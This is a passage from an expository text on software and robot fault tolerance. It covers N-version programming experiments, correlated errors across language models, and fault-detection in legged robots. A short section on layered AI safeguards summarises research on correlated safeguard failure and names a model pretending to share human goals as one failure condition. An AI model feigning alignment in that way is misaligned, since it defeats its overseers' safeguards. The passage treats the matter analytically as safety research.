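Extra copies of the same software can protect a system from some software failures, although Huhns, Holderfield and Zavala Gutierrez conclude in *Achieving Software Robustness via Large-Scale Multiagent Systems* that such copies bring no benefit because they fail in identical ways. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, cite records of fault-tolerant Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely coupled machines and tolerated 82 per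 cent of the failures that software caused. Many bugs appear only when the program and operating system are in a particular state, and the two machines were often in slightly different states. Ariane's two units lacked this difference because they were measuring the same flight at the same moment.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

One remedy for shared bugs is N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs from the same specification and a voter compares the results. Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate, described the method's "fundamental conjecture" as the idea that independent programming efforts would rarely lead to similar errors at the same point.

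In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson reported a direct test. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

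Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer missed a case when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. The shared faults the researchers had identified involved programs from both universities, so having the same teachers doesn't explain the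 overlap.

Voting still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one version and 0.00004 for three versions with a vote, an improvement of about 17 times. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600 times.

### The dispute over the experiment

Avižienis and three of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had tested casual classroom programming. They argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before the programs went into use. In their own experiment at UCLA, they removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

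Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also pointed out that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because programs can fail on the same input due to different faults, as many of theirs did. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later repeated the analysis with 20 programs, developed by teams at four universities using a process similar to UCLA's. The group also found that failures were not independent. This is strong evidence that the original result wasn't merely due to careless students, though the original study covered only one small problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines.

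Another objection was that Knight and Leveson counted it as a failure of the whole system when two out of three programs gave different wrong answers. In that case, the voter sees three different outputs and can raise an alarm instead of passing on a wrong value. Knight and Leveson replied that if this didn't count as a failure, one could make any program perfectly reliable by having it abort every time.

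Which definition is more useful depends on whether the agent can safely stop. Swedish State Railways ran two separately written signalling programs and turned the signals red when the programs disagreed. For a railway, an alarm is much better than a wrong answer. A rocket can't stop in flight, so it needs a majority of its copies to be right.

### Why separate programmers fail together

A year before the experiment was published, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that people who never communicate can write programs that fail together because some inputs are harder than others.

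Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a given specification. The difficulty θ of an input is the fraction of these programs that fail on it. If one picks two programs at random, both fail on that input with probability θ², since the choices are independent. The agent meets many different inputs, so one then has to average over them, weighting each by how often it occurs:

- One program fails with probability E[θ], the average difficulty.
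- Both programs fail with probability E[θ²].

The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Therefore

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the joint failure probability assuming independent failures. The variance can't be negative, so the true probability is at least as high. The two are equal only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

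The difference can be large. Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs have θ = 0.5 and no program ever fails on the others. A single program then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.005² = 0.000025, but the true probability is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, which is 100 times higher. A program fails on one input in 200 on average, but when one program has failed, the input must be a hard one, on which the other fails half the time.

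Voting among three or more programs doesn't reduce the failure rate here. On the hard inputs, the majority is wrong half the time, so the vote fails with probability 0.005, the same as one program.

Eckhardt and Lee also considered a milder case, where even the hardest inputs cause only 10 per cent of programs to fail and a single program fails on about two in 10,000 inputs. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion took 17 versions, compared with five if failures were independent. If some inputs cause more than half of all programs to fail, adding versions can eventually make the system less reliable, because a majority vote among more versions is more likely to be wrong on those inputs. In one of their examples, reliability peaks at seven versions.

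This is also a reason to be careful with the beta factor, which sums up all shared failures in one number, whereas θ varies from input to input. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture this variation. A designer who measures β on routine inputs may get a figure that is far too low for hard ones.

### Making versions fail on different inputs

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from the same population, so an input that is hard for one programmer is, on average, equally hard for another. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods. Let θ_A be the difficulty of an input for method A, and θ_B its difficulty for method B. The probability that one version of each kind fails on the same input is

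E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance measures whether the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, which happens when inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. The pair then fails together less often than independent versions would.

In the earlier example, suppose that method A has trouble with 1 per cent of inputs and method B with a different 1 per cent. Each version still fails with probability 0.005, but the two never fail together. We would expect 25 joint failures in a million inputs if the failures were independent, and 2,500 if both methods had trouble with the same inputs. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes Eckhardt and Lee's result as the worst case, even when the covariance is positive. If the methods are equally good, mixing them therefore risks little loss of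 reliability, though developing two methods costs more.

Methods that back each other up should have trouble with different inputs. Managers can require teams to use different programming languages or design techniques, but the teams may still stumble on the same parts of the problem. These differences also don't help if the mistake is in the specification the teams share. Ariane's specification left out the Ariane 5 trajectory and required a shutdown after any exception. A second team might have protected the conversion by chance, but the specification would have given it no reason to. An agent that switches among methods that use different information is more likely to avoid shared mistakes.

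Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether separate software versions are worth developing. Airbus used them in the A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against them for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure caused by a software design fault in a system with diverse versions. However, they considered the published data insufficient to show how much the diversity had helped, or whether spending the same money elsewhere would have improved reliability more.

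Testing can't establish that versions fail independently in the most critical systems. By Littlewood and colleagues' figures, it takes about 46,000 trials without a failure to be 99 per cent confident that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 uses. If two such versions are independent, they fail together no more than once in 100 million uses, but confirming that directly would take about 460 million trials without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, likewise argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such high reliability. They also found the theoretical arguments for it too weak.

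### Language models that make the same mistake

Cost used to be one of the main objections to N-version programming, but language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code, reports that people have begun to experiment with this. Correlated failures remain a problem. Programs from a single model come from one population in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, and that population is probably narrower than the students at two universities.

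Repeated samples from one model have the same weakness. If every wrong sample for a given step gives the same answer, more votes help when the chance that a sample is wrong is below one half and hurt when it is above. The average error rate across steps doesn't show how many steps more votes would hurt.

Recent measurements suggest that using models from different companies often reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often pairs of models choose the same answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. On HELM, a public collection of benchmark results, one model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22 per cent of all the questions.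 The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

That pair was an extreme case, but the study also found that more accurate models generally had more strongly correlated errors. Better models therefore reduce q but may increase β, so a vote among them gains less than their individual scores suggest.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When models got a question in this legal benchmark wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, but a majority vote gives no way to identify which one.

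The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to voting, because weaker models get equal votes and choosing the best model requires knowing in advance which one it is. But if 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right on 99.6 per cent of the questions, so weak voters alone are unlikely to explain a score of 84.3.

Some pairs of models share far fewer mistakes than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. In four pairs tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figure ranged from 2.1 to 46.5 per cent. A low figure can mean that the models choose different wrong answers or that they rarely err on the same question, and either helps when models vote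 on an answer. Anyone who wants models to check each other should therefore measure their shared errors on the intended task, because whether the models come from different companies is a poor guide to how many errors they share.

### Layers of AI safeguards

The same problem arises with defence in depth, where developers combine several techniques to stop an AI system from causing harm. No single safeguard has to be perfect, because the others should stop whatever gets past it.

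Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue that the value of redundant safeguards depends on how far their failures are correlated. They imagine ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, that probability is 0.1, so the other nine techniques add nothing. Even a modest correlation makes joint failure far more likely than it would be under independence. With a beta factor of 0.1, all ten techniques fail together in about one in 100 cases.

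Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques with seven conditions that might make a technique fail. The techniques include training a model on human ratings of its answers, having two AIs debate in front of a human judge, and altering a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. The conditions include developers being unwilling to accept the worse performance that safety may require, a sudden jump in capabilities, and a model learning early in training to pretend that it shares human goals. They tentatively conclude that many of these conditions threaten several techniques at once, though the techniques differ considerably.

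This analysis is theoretical, and nobody has measured the correlations. A condition that threatens two safeguards won't necessarily make both fail, just as an input with θ = 0.5 doesn't make every program fail. The ten-in-a-row calculation is still a poor basis for confidence, because no one has shown that the failures are independent, and there are plausible reasons to think they aren't.

Dung and Mai conclude that research should often prioritise techniques that fail under different conditions from the existing ones, even if they fail more often. Suppose the first safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time. Adding a second that fails 5 per cent of the time, and only when the first does, leaves a 5 per cent risk that both fail. Adding one that fails 20 per cent of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 2 per cent risk.

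## Several different methods for one job

One way to get a backup that fails under different conditions is to use redundant methods, which are different procedures that reach the same goal. (Biologists use the word degeneracy for something similar in living things.)

For example, the hospital robot's wheel counter and marker reader are redundant ways to find its position. The marker reader needs a clean lens and enough light, but it still works when the wheels slip.

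A designer can check how independent two methods are by listing what each one needs, including sensors, motors, power, stored data and assumptions about the surroundings. Anything on both lists can disable both methods if it fails. Both of the robot's methods need the battery and the floor plan, so having two methods doesn't help if the floor plan is out of date.

Choosing between different methods is harder than choosing between copies. Three copies of a counter measure the same quantity, so a voter can compare their outputs and take the majority. But a robot that finds a bed parked across the corridor could squeeze past, wait or take another route, and it can't choose among these by majority vote. It has to pick one, see how well it works, and decide when to give up on it.

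### Learning more than one way

In *Robustness and Recovery*, Minsky suggested that brains get redundant methods from a very simple kind of learning he called accumulation. When an agent finds a new way to reach a goal, it keeps the old one, and gradually collects a family of "subagents" that reach the goal in different ways. If injury disables some of them, the others can still do the job.

Minsky thought accumulation had more advantages than duplication because it makes an agent versatile as well as robust. A child who can get a book from a high shelf by stretching, climbing on a chair or asking an adult has other options when an ankle is sprained or there is no chair in the room. Extra copies of the stretching method would help only if one of the copies failed.

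He also warned that damage to such a collection may hardly show until the reserves are nearly exhausted. Suppose an agent has five equally good methods for a job, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of breaking in any year. After ten years, the agent still has an 88 per cent chance of doing the job perfectly. But if it can still do the job, there is more than a one in three chance that it has only one working method left.

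From outside, this looks like the opposite of graceful degradation, because performance stays at 1 until the last method breaks and then drops to 0. A disagreement detector like the Saturn V's can't reveal the failed methods if the agent uses only one method at a time. So the agent has to test its unused methods occasionally and keep count of how many still work.

### Trying another method when results fall short

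Payton, Keirsey and colleagues (1992), in *Do whatever works*, investigated a way of switching methods without finding out what has broken. The roboticist Cynthia Ferrell, in *Robust Agent Control of an Autonomous Robot with Many Sensors and Actuators*, explains it with their example of an autonomous submarine that has to stay clear of the sea floor. The submarine has four methods:

- Pitch up with the fins, which is the preferred method.
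- Pitch up with the forward ballast.
- Increase buoyancy.
- Back away from the bottom with the propeller.

Each method comes with a performance model that predicts how well the method should work, and the controller compares this prediction with what happens. If the mechanism that moves the fins breaks, the submarine doesn't pull away from the bottom as the model predicts, so the controller switches to the forward ballast without having to diagnose the fault. If that does too little, it goes on through the list until the results are acceptable.

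Because the controller monitors only results, the scheme also covers problems other than broken parts. Ferrell says it addresses high-level failures, such as a situation nobody programmed the robot to handle. A submarine caught in a strong downward current could switch methods, just as it could with a broken fin.

Ferrell thought the scheme was poorly suited to hardware faults for two reasons. First, it treats the symptoms and ignores the cause, so the agent may have to try several methods before it finds one that works. If a walking robot with several stored gaits broke a leg, it would have to stumble through unstable gaits until it came to a stable one. Second, the controller does nothing until behaviour becomes unacceptably bad. If the sensors that detect holes fail, the robot might discover this only by walking off a cliff.

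Both objections are about time. Suppose the submarine is sinking at one metre a second and the controller needs five seconds to judge each method. If the fins and the forward ballast both fail, the submarine is ten metres lower by the time it tries the third method. This is harmless if it started 200 metres above the sea floor, but if it started eight metres above, it would hit the floor first. The controller could judge each method sooner, but it would abandon more methods that were working and only needed another second or two.

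Methods that look separate can share a part. The submarine's four methods use different equipment to move it, but Ferrell notes that everything that triggers them in Payton and colleagues' example depends on an altitude sensor. If that sensor fails, the submarine gets worse at avoiding the bottom, however many ways it has of climbing. If the controller also uses the altitude reading to judge success, a faulty sensor can lead the controller to reject a method that works.

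### Why Hannibal doesn't store alternatives

Ferrell developed a different approach on Hannibal, a six-legged robot built at MIT under Rodney Brooks to explore how small rovers might travel over other planets. It weighed about 6 pounds (2.7 kilograms) and had more than 100 sensors, 19 powered joints and 8 computers. Its controller used Brooks's layered design and ran about 1,500 small programs at the same time. A sensor failed about once every two weeks, often because moving joints had broken its wires, and an actuator (a motor and the parts attached to it) failed about once every three months.

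Hannibal walked using "virtual sensors", programs that combine readings from several physical sensors to determine, for example, whether a foot is on the ground. A wrong result could trigger the wrong behaviour. Ferrell wanted the virtual sensors to stay correct when physical sensors failed, so that the fault would not affect the programs controlling the walk.

She first tried redundant virtual sensors for each question, with a majority vote to decide between them, but gave this up for four reasons:

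- The vote is no longer reliable once most of the sensors have failed.
- Several programs for each question on each leg took up too much of the robot's small memory.
- One broken sensor weakens every virtual sensor that uses it, so a few faults can spoil most of the votes.
- The virtual sensors aren't equally good, and their ranking changes when something breaks.

She illustrates the changing ranking with three imagined ground-contact detectors. One uses leg position, force and ankle readings, another only the ankle reading, and the third only the force reading. Normally the three-input detector is the most reliable and should be able to outvote the others. If the position sensor fails, that detector becomes the least reliable, and the other two should overrule it. The arbiter therefore needs information about which physical sensors are working before it can weigh the votes. But an agent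 with that information can use a single detector and exclude the readings from failed sensors.

Hannibal worked this way. Each leg had one adaptive virtual sensor for each question, and when one of the sensor's inputs failed, the sensor changed how it used its inputs. Similarly, Ferrell wrote one walking program whose gait depended on an adjustable parameter, instead of a separate program for each gait.

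### Deciding that a sensor is broken

A robot has to detect a fault before it can adapt to it. Ferrell, in *Failure Recognition and Fault Tolerance of an Autonomous Robot*, calls detection the hard part, because the robot doesn't know in advance what a sensor should read. A foot may come down on solid ground at one step and in a hole at the next, producing quite different readings that are both correct. Hannibal had no map from which to predict the readings, so it used two indirect checks.

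The first method checked whether each sensor's readings were plausible over time. Hannibal had no information about the terrain, but it had information about how its legs were programmed to move. Ferrell divided each phase of a step into start, middle and end states, plus an exception state for events such as stepping into a hole. She used the robot's walks to work out which readings went with which state. While the leg moved, a program recorded when each sensor indicated each state. If the states came in the wrong order or at the wrong time, the program lowered its confidence in the sensor.

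A broken sensor can still give plausible readings, such as solid ground when the foot is in a hole. Hannibal therefore also compared complementary sensors, which measure different things but carry information about the same event. For ground contact, one sensor measured the shoulder angle, another the load on the leg, and a third how far the ankle had compressed. Ten times a second, each sensor voted for every leg state consistent with its reading. The controller threw out states that the leg couldn't have reached yet and chose the one with the most votes. It then reduced its confidence in any sensor that hadn't voted for the winner.

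Ferrell compares this to seeing that the thermometer outside your window reads 90 degrees Fahrenheit, then touching the glass and finding it ice cold. You can conclude that the thermometer is broken without knowing the true temperature.

Hannibal kept a running score for each sensor, which Ferrell called its pain level. A discrepancy in either check raised the score, and agreement lowered it. When the score passed a threshold, the controller treated the sensor as broken. One bad reading wasn't enough to pass the threshold, and after a transient error the score fell again as the sensor returned to normal.

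The size of the steps determines which faults this mechanism can catch. Suppose each discrepancy adds *a* to the score and each agreement subtracts *b*. If a fraction *f* of the checks produce discrepancies, the score tends to rise only if

f × a > (1 − f) × b, or f > b / (a + b)

If the steps are equal, a sensor has to look wrong more than half the time for its score to keep rising. An intermittent fault that shows up in one check out of ten would probably go unnoticed unless *a* were more than nine times *b*. But with steps that uneven, a few harmless glitches close together could make the system treat a healthy sensor as broken. Ferrell acknowledges that lowering the threshold or adding more pain per discrepancy speeds up the response but makes the system more sensitive to transient faults.

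### Walking with fewer sensors

Once Hannibal classified a sensor as broken, it masked the fault. Its virtual sensors ignored that sensor's readings, and the sensor was excluded from the vote on the state of the leg. Hannibal kept checking the sensor against the others, though, so that if it was repaired or had been wrongly classified, its pain level could fall and it could return to use.

Some sensors only drifted, so they needed correcting rather than ignoring. A recalibration program recorded the highest reading from the shoulder sensor each time the leg swung forward, and used it to update the reference value for a fully raised leg. The leg rarely reached its lowest position, because Hannibal rarely stepped in a hole. The program therefore calculated the lowest reference value from the highest one, assuming that drift shifts all of a sensor's readings by the same amount.

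With fewer working sensors, Hannibal also needed stronger evidence from each one and took longer to decide whether a leg had touched the ground. If only the shoulder position sensor was left, the safest sign of contact was that the leg had stopped moving before reaching its lowest point. The force and ankle sensors measured the load directly, so they could signal contact sooner. When one of them was working, the controller could accept a leg that had only slowed down as evidence of contact.

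Ferrell measured the effect by testing the ground-contact detector 200 times with each set of sensors. Hannibal didn't start its next step until every stepping leg had reported contact, so a slow decision made it pause.

| Working sensors | Successes in 200 trials | Extra pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Position, force and ankle | 200 | 3 |
| Position and force | 200 | 8 |
| Position and ankle | 200 | 9 |
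| Position only | 200 | 120 |

(Every set also includes the leg's speed, which Hannibal derived from the position signal.)

The detector stayed accurate with every set of sensors, but became slower as it lost them. These measurements also illustrate Minsky's warning. Losing one sensor caused only five or six more pauses, which an observer would hardly notice. Losing a second left no spare and caused a large increase.

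The perfect scores show that accuracy didn't collapse when sensors failed, but they can't rule out smaller differences between the four sets. A detector that fails 1.5 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 200 trials without an error. If each of six legs relied on such a detector, a mistake could occur every dozen or so full cycles of steps.

### Losing a leg

Ignoring one sensor doesn't help if a shoulder motor fails, because the leg can no longer support the body. Ferrell called this a catastrophic or global failure because it affects the balance of the whole robot. Hannibal had no special test for a dead motor. When the leg stopped moving as programmed, its position, force and ankle sensors all stopped matching their models, so they all appeared broken. The same thing happened when a leg's local computer failed, because none of that leg's signals arrived.

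Hannibal couldn't tell these causes apart, but it didn't need to, because the remedy was the same for all of them. It stopped using the leg and switched to a slow gait that was stable on the other five. The broken leg's ground-contact detector also had to report contact permanently, because otherwise the other legs would have kept waiting for that leg to touch down.

Each leg had its own pain level, which fell slowly after the controller disabled the leg. When the level reached a lower threshold, Hannibal tried the leg again. If the leg worked, the robot resumed using it, and if not, the pain rose and the controller disabled the leg again. Without these retries, a false alarm would have disabled the leg for the rest of the mission.

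Ferrell tested the system mainly by disconnecting wires to the sensors and the shoulder motor of the left front leg while Hannibal walked. She disabled parts alone, together and one after another. Hannibal detected and recovered from local faults in less than one step cycle, and from global ones within two. It resumed using repaired parts just as quickly. The robot also faced an unplanned test when the shaft of a shoulder motor sheared off.

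The result was safe but slow. In her longer account, Ferrell reports that Hannibal walked significantly more slowly with a disabled leg than in its slow gait with all six legs working. It was only borderline stable if the leg was missing, so where possible the controller braked the disabled leg's motors and let the foot rest on the ground for a little extra support.

She estimates that Hannibal could have up to 54 faults and still walk on flat ground, if they were in the right places. Two global failures could stop it if they hit two legs other than the middle pair. These figures come from reasoning about the robot's geometry, not from tests.

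### What the approach depends on

Hannibal could identify what had broken, which gave it an advantage over a robot that tries one stored method after another. Ferrell had saved memory by not storing several virtual sensors for each question, but the programs for detecting and handling faults still used a great deal of it. She estimates that they took up as much space as all the programs for walking and crossing rough terrain combined.

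The models fitted the ground on which Ferrell developed them, and she notes that healthy sensors might look faulty if Hannibal walked through mud. The checks also assumed that a broken sensor behaves differently from a working one. They covered sensors, actuators and the local computers in the legs, but not software bugs, which she says were far less common on Hannibal.

Hannibal could adapt only because it had redundant methods of sensing and walking. It had several sensors that responded to ground contact in different ways, and more legs than it needed to stand. Its adaptive programs determined how to combine these methods. Ferrell therefore draws too sharp a contrast when she presents her approach as adaptivity instead of redundancy. Stengel's overview of the field, *Intelligent Failure-Tolerant Control*, treats the two as complementary, with adaptive control making use of redundant sensors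 and actuators.

Ferrell specifically rejected trying complete methods one by one without diagnosing the fault. Her argument is convincing for a robot near a cliff with a broken wire and only a few stored gaits. It is weaker for a robot that has many more stored gaits and a better way to search them.

### Thirteen thousand stored gaits

Two decades later, in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) argued for the opposite choice. They objected that self-diagnosing robots need expensive sensors and that engineers can't foresee every kind of damage. Recovery often fails because the diagnosis is wrong or nobody has prepared a suitable plan. An injured animal can find a less painful way to limp without diagnosing its injury.

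A six-legged robot stored its alternative gaits in a map. Each gait's place in the map depended on the proportion of time each leg spent on the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. Six legs with five options each give 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations. Before the robot walked, a computer simulated millions of gaits and kept the fastest one it found for each combination. This filled about 13,000 places in the map, each with a predicted speed.

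At roughly eight seconds per trial, it would take about 30 hours to test every gait on a damaged robot. The robot avoids this by learning about many gaits from each trial:

1. It picks a gait that has a high predicted speed or an uncertain one.
2. It walks with that gait for a few seconds and measures its actual speed.
3. It corrects the prediction for that gait, and also for similar gaits, by an amount that depends on how similar they are.
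4. It stops when a gait it has tested reaches more than 90 per cent of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

The third step uses a statistical model called a Gaussian process. In the simplest case, with one accurate measurement, the new prediction for gait *x* after a test of gait *y* is

new(x) = old(x) + k × (measured(y) − old(y))

where *k* runs from 0 for unrelated gaits to 1 for identical ones. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres a second for a gait that puts a lot of weight on the left middle leg, but that leg is missing and the robot manages only 0.05. A similar gait with k = 0.8 and a prediction of 0.28 drops to 0.08. A very different gait with k = 0.1 and a prediction of 0.25 drops only to 0.225, so it is now the better one to try. One bad result has ruled out a whole family of gaits that rely on the missing leg, though the robot has no idea that a leg is missing.

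Cully and colleagues compared the resulting gaits with a standard hand-designed one. The speeds found by trial are medians of 40 runs.

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait found by trial (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

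In the four conditions with an unrepaired leg, the robot typically needed 8 trials and 66 seconds. Most runs took between 24 and 134 seconds. The method also worked on a robotic arm with 14 combinations of stuck and misaligned joints, usually in less than half a minute.

These results answer much of Ferrell's objection that trial and error takes too many tries, but they don't show that it works better than diagnosis. The standard gait stands on three legs at a time and can't adapt, so it was bound to do badly with a leg missing. Comparison with a robot like Hannibal, which changes its gait after losing a leg, would have been a harder test.

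Her objection that behaviour must get worse first still holds, because the robot starts searching only when it senses a drop in performance. It then walks badly for about a minute, whereas Hannibal needed no more than two step cycles. The search also relies on a depth camera to measure walking speed. If the camera fails, the robot can't tell good gaits from bad ones, so its 13,000 alternatives are of little use.

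To have many methods, a robot also needs a body that can move in many ways. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a related technique that relies on some of an intact robot's best behaviours still working after damage. This is mainly true of complex robots, such as humanoids and machines with many legs. A two-wheeled hospital robot that loses a motor has no such behaviours to fall back on.

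### Choosing between diagnosis and trial

A simple calculation shows when diagnosis is worth the time. Suppose that finding a working method by trial takes T seconds on average. A diagnosis takes d seconds and is right with probability c, in which case the agent can go straight to a method that works. If the diagnosis is wrong, the agent has to run the trials anyway. Diagnosing first then takes d + (1 − c) × T seconds on average, which is less than T if

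d < c × T

If T is 66 seconds, as for Cully and colleagues' robot, an agent that identifies 90 per cent of faults correctly can spend up to 59 seconds on diagnosis. If most faults are ones that nobody foresaw and the agent identifies only 5 per cent correctly, spending more than about three seconds wastes time.

Known hardware faults are usually quick to identify and have an obvious remedy. Scheutz and Kramer, in *Reflection and Reasoning Mechanisms for Failure Detection and Recovery*, built a robot controller whose modules regularly signal to each other that they are still running. When a module stops signalling, the controller looks up what the module did and what else could do it. For example, if a speech recogniser has lost its microphone, the controller can replace it with a program that accepts typed commands. Trying replacements at random would be pointless, since the agent already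 knows which module has failed. However, like a watchdog timer, the signal does not reveal when a speech recogniser is still running but getting words wrong.

A diagnosis only has to be precise enough to select a remedy. Murphy and Hershberger (1999) made this an explicit rule in *Handling Sensing Failures in Autonomous Mobile Robots*. When sensing fails, their system lists possible explanations and has the robot test them, but it skips the tests if every explanation calls for the same recovery. Hannibal followed the same rule implicitly when it disabled a leg without finding out whether the motor or the local computer had failed.

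Preparing a plan for every possible fault becomes impractical when faults accumulate. *Can autonomous systems be built w/ low cost, robust reactive networks?*, a lecture slide, gives the example of a seven-year mission with one failure a year. If any of n faults can occur each year, there are n⁷ possible histories, or 1.28 billion for n = 20. Even if only the set of broken parts matters and no part breaks twice, there are 77,520 cases. The slide concludes that the agent has to reason about faults on board instead of looking up a stored response. Cully and colleagues avoid the problem by mapping gaits instead of faults, so their map stays the same size however many kinds of damage are possible.

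Some problems don't involve a broken part. Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, studied reports from about 450 dives by Sentry, an underwater research robot. Mechanical and electrical failures were the most common kind, so it makes sense to prepare for known hardware faults. But on one dive, a methane sensor attached to the outside of Sentry created so much uneven drag that the robot was hard to control above 0.6 metres a second. It finished its survey on a wandering course, and the operators planned to limit its speed on the following surveys. A search through a list of broken modules would have found nothing wrong, but an agent would probably have found the remedy by trying a lower speed.

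Diagnosis can also go beyond a fixed list. In *Self-Debugging Robots*, Thierauf and Scheutz describe a framework in which a robot comes up with possible explanations for an unexpected fault and then acts to test them. Each test is also an action with consequences, so diagnosis and trial overlap. This could be better than trying methods blindly if a few easy tests can rule out many of the methods.

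The calculation above counts only time, but for many agents the danger of each trial matters more. If every trial has a 1 per cent chance of a fall that destroys the robot, eight trials have a combined risk of nearly 8 per cent. A robot on a laboratory floor can accept that many failed attempts. A robot on the edge of a crater should instead use a method it already has good reason to consider safe, even if it is slow, and wait until it reaches level ground to search for a faster one.

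## Functions spread over many parts

In *Robustness and Recovery*, Minsky also described machines in which each function is spread over a range of places and each part contributes a little to several functions. He called this arrangement distributed processes. A designer can list the parts that do a given job in a machine with duplicate modules or redundant methods, but there is no short list for a distributed process. If a small portion of the machine breaks, many functions get slightly worse, but none disappears.

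The parts can be very simple. *Distributed Memory*, a later section of Minsky's book, describes memory as layers of agents that only weigh evidence, each with its own threshold for responding.

A machine whose functions are spread over many parts can fail gradually or suddenly, depending on whether those functions have thresholds. Imagine 100 parts that each supply 1 per cent of the signal behind every function. Losing one part leaves every function with 99 per cent of its signal. If the quality of the work is proportional to the signal, performance falls smoothly as more parts fail, which is called graceful degradation. But if each function needs at least 60 per cent of its signal to work, the machine runs normally with up to 40 parts lost, and losing the 41st stops every function at once.

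Duplicate modules and redundant methods take damage differently.

| | Duplication | Redundant methods | Distributed processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part fails | No function is lost | The agent loses one method and may work more slowly | Many functions get slightly worse |
| Half the parts fail | With ten copies, about one function in 1,000 is lost | Jobs survive if at least one of their methods is intact | Every function is much weaker, and all may stop together |
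| Finding the damage | Easy, by comparing copies | Fairly easy, since the broken method fails when the agent tries it | Hard, since no single symptom points to the broken part |

Repair is also harder. Minsky suggested that this is why brain cells don't regenerate as cells in other tissues do. A brain stores what it has learned in the connections between its cells, so a new cell would be of little use unless healing also restored the old cell's connections.

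### Degeneracy in living things

Biologists distinguish redundancy in the narrow sense, meaning spare capacity of the same kind, from degeneracy, where structurally different parts can perform the same function. The computer scientist Gerald Jay Sussman gives examples of both in *Building Robust Systems* (2007). Kidneys are redundant because two have far more capacity than the body needs, so a person with only one has no obvious incapacity. Degeneracy lets a person with a damaged finger pick up an object by arranging the other fingers differently, and lets the body get energy from carbohydrates, fats or proteins, each through different chemistry. Sussman acknowledges that the boundary between redundancy and degeneracy is fuzzy.

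Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and Complexity in Biological Systems*, collected examples of degeneracy at many levels, from the genetic code to communication between animals. They argued that evolution by natural selection both requires it and inevitably produces it. Sussman gives one reason why degeneracy helps. If a change in the environment disables one of several mechanisms for an essential function, the creature survives on the others. The disabled mechanism can then mutate without endangering the creature, and may become useful again.

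Degenerate parts usually have other functions too. The fingers that take over for a damaged one were already used for other things, whereas a spare wheel counter is only a backup. When many parts overlap like this, each function uses several parts and each part serves several functions, which is close to what Minsky meant by a distributed process.

Sussman says engineers almost never build in degeneracy intentionally. That claim is too strong if it covers N-version programming or Hannibal's complementary ground-contact sensors. It better describes ordinary software, where programmers often regard a second way of doing something as clutter. He quotes a principle of the Python programming language that there should preferably be only one obvious way to do a task.

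### What yeast can do without

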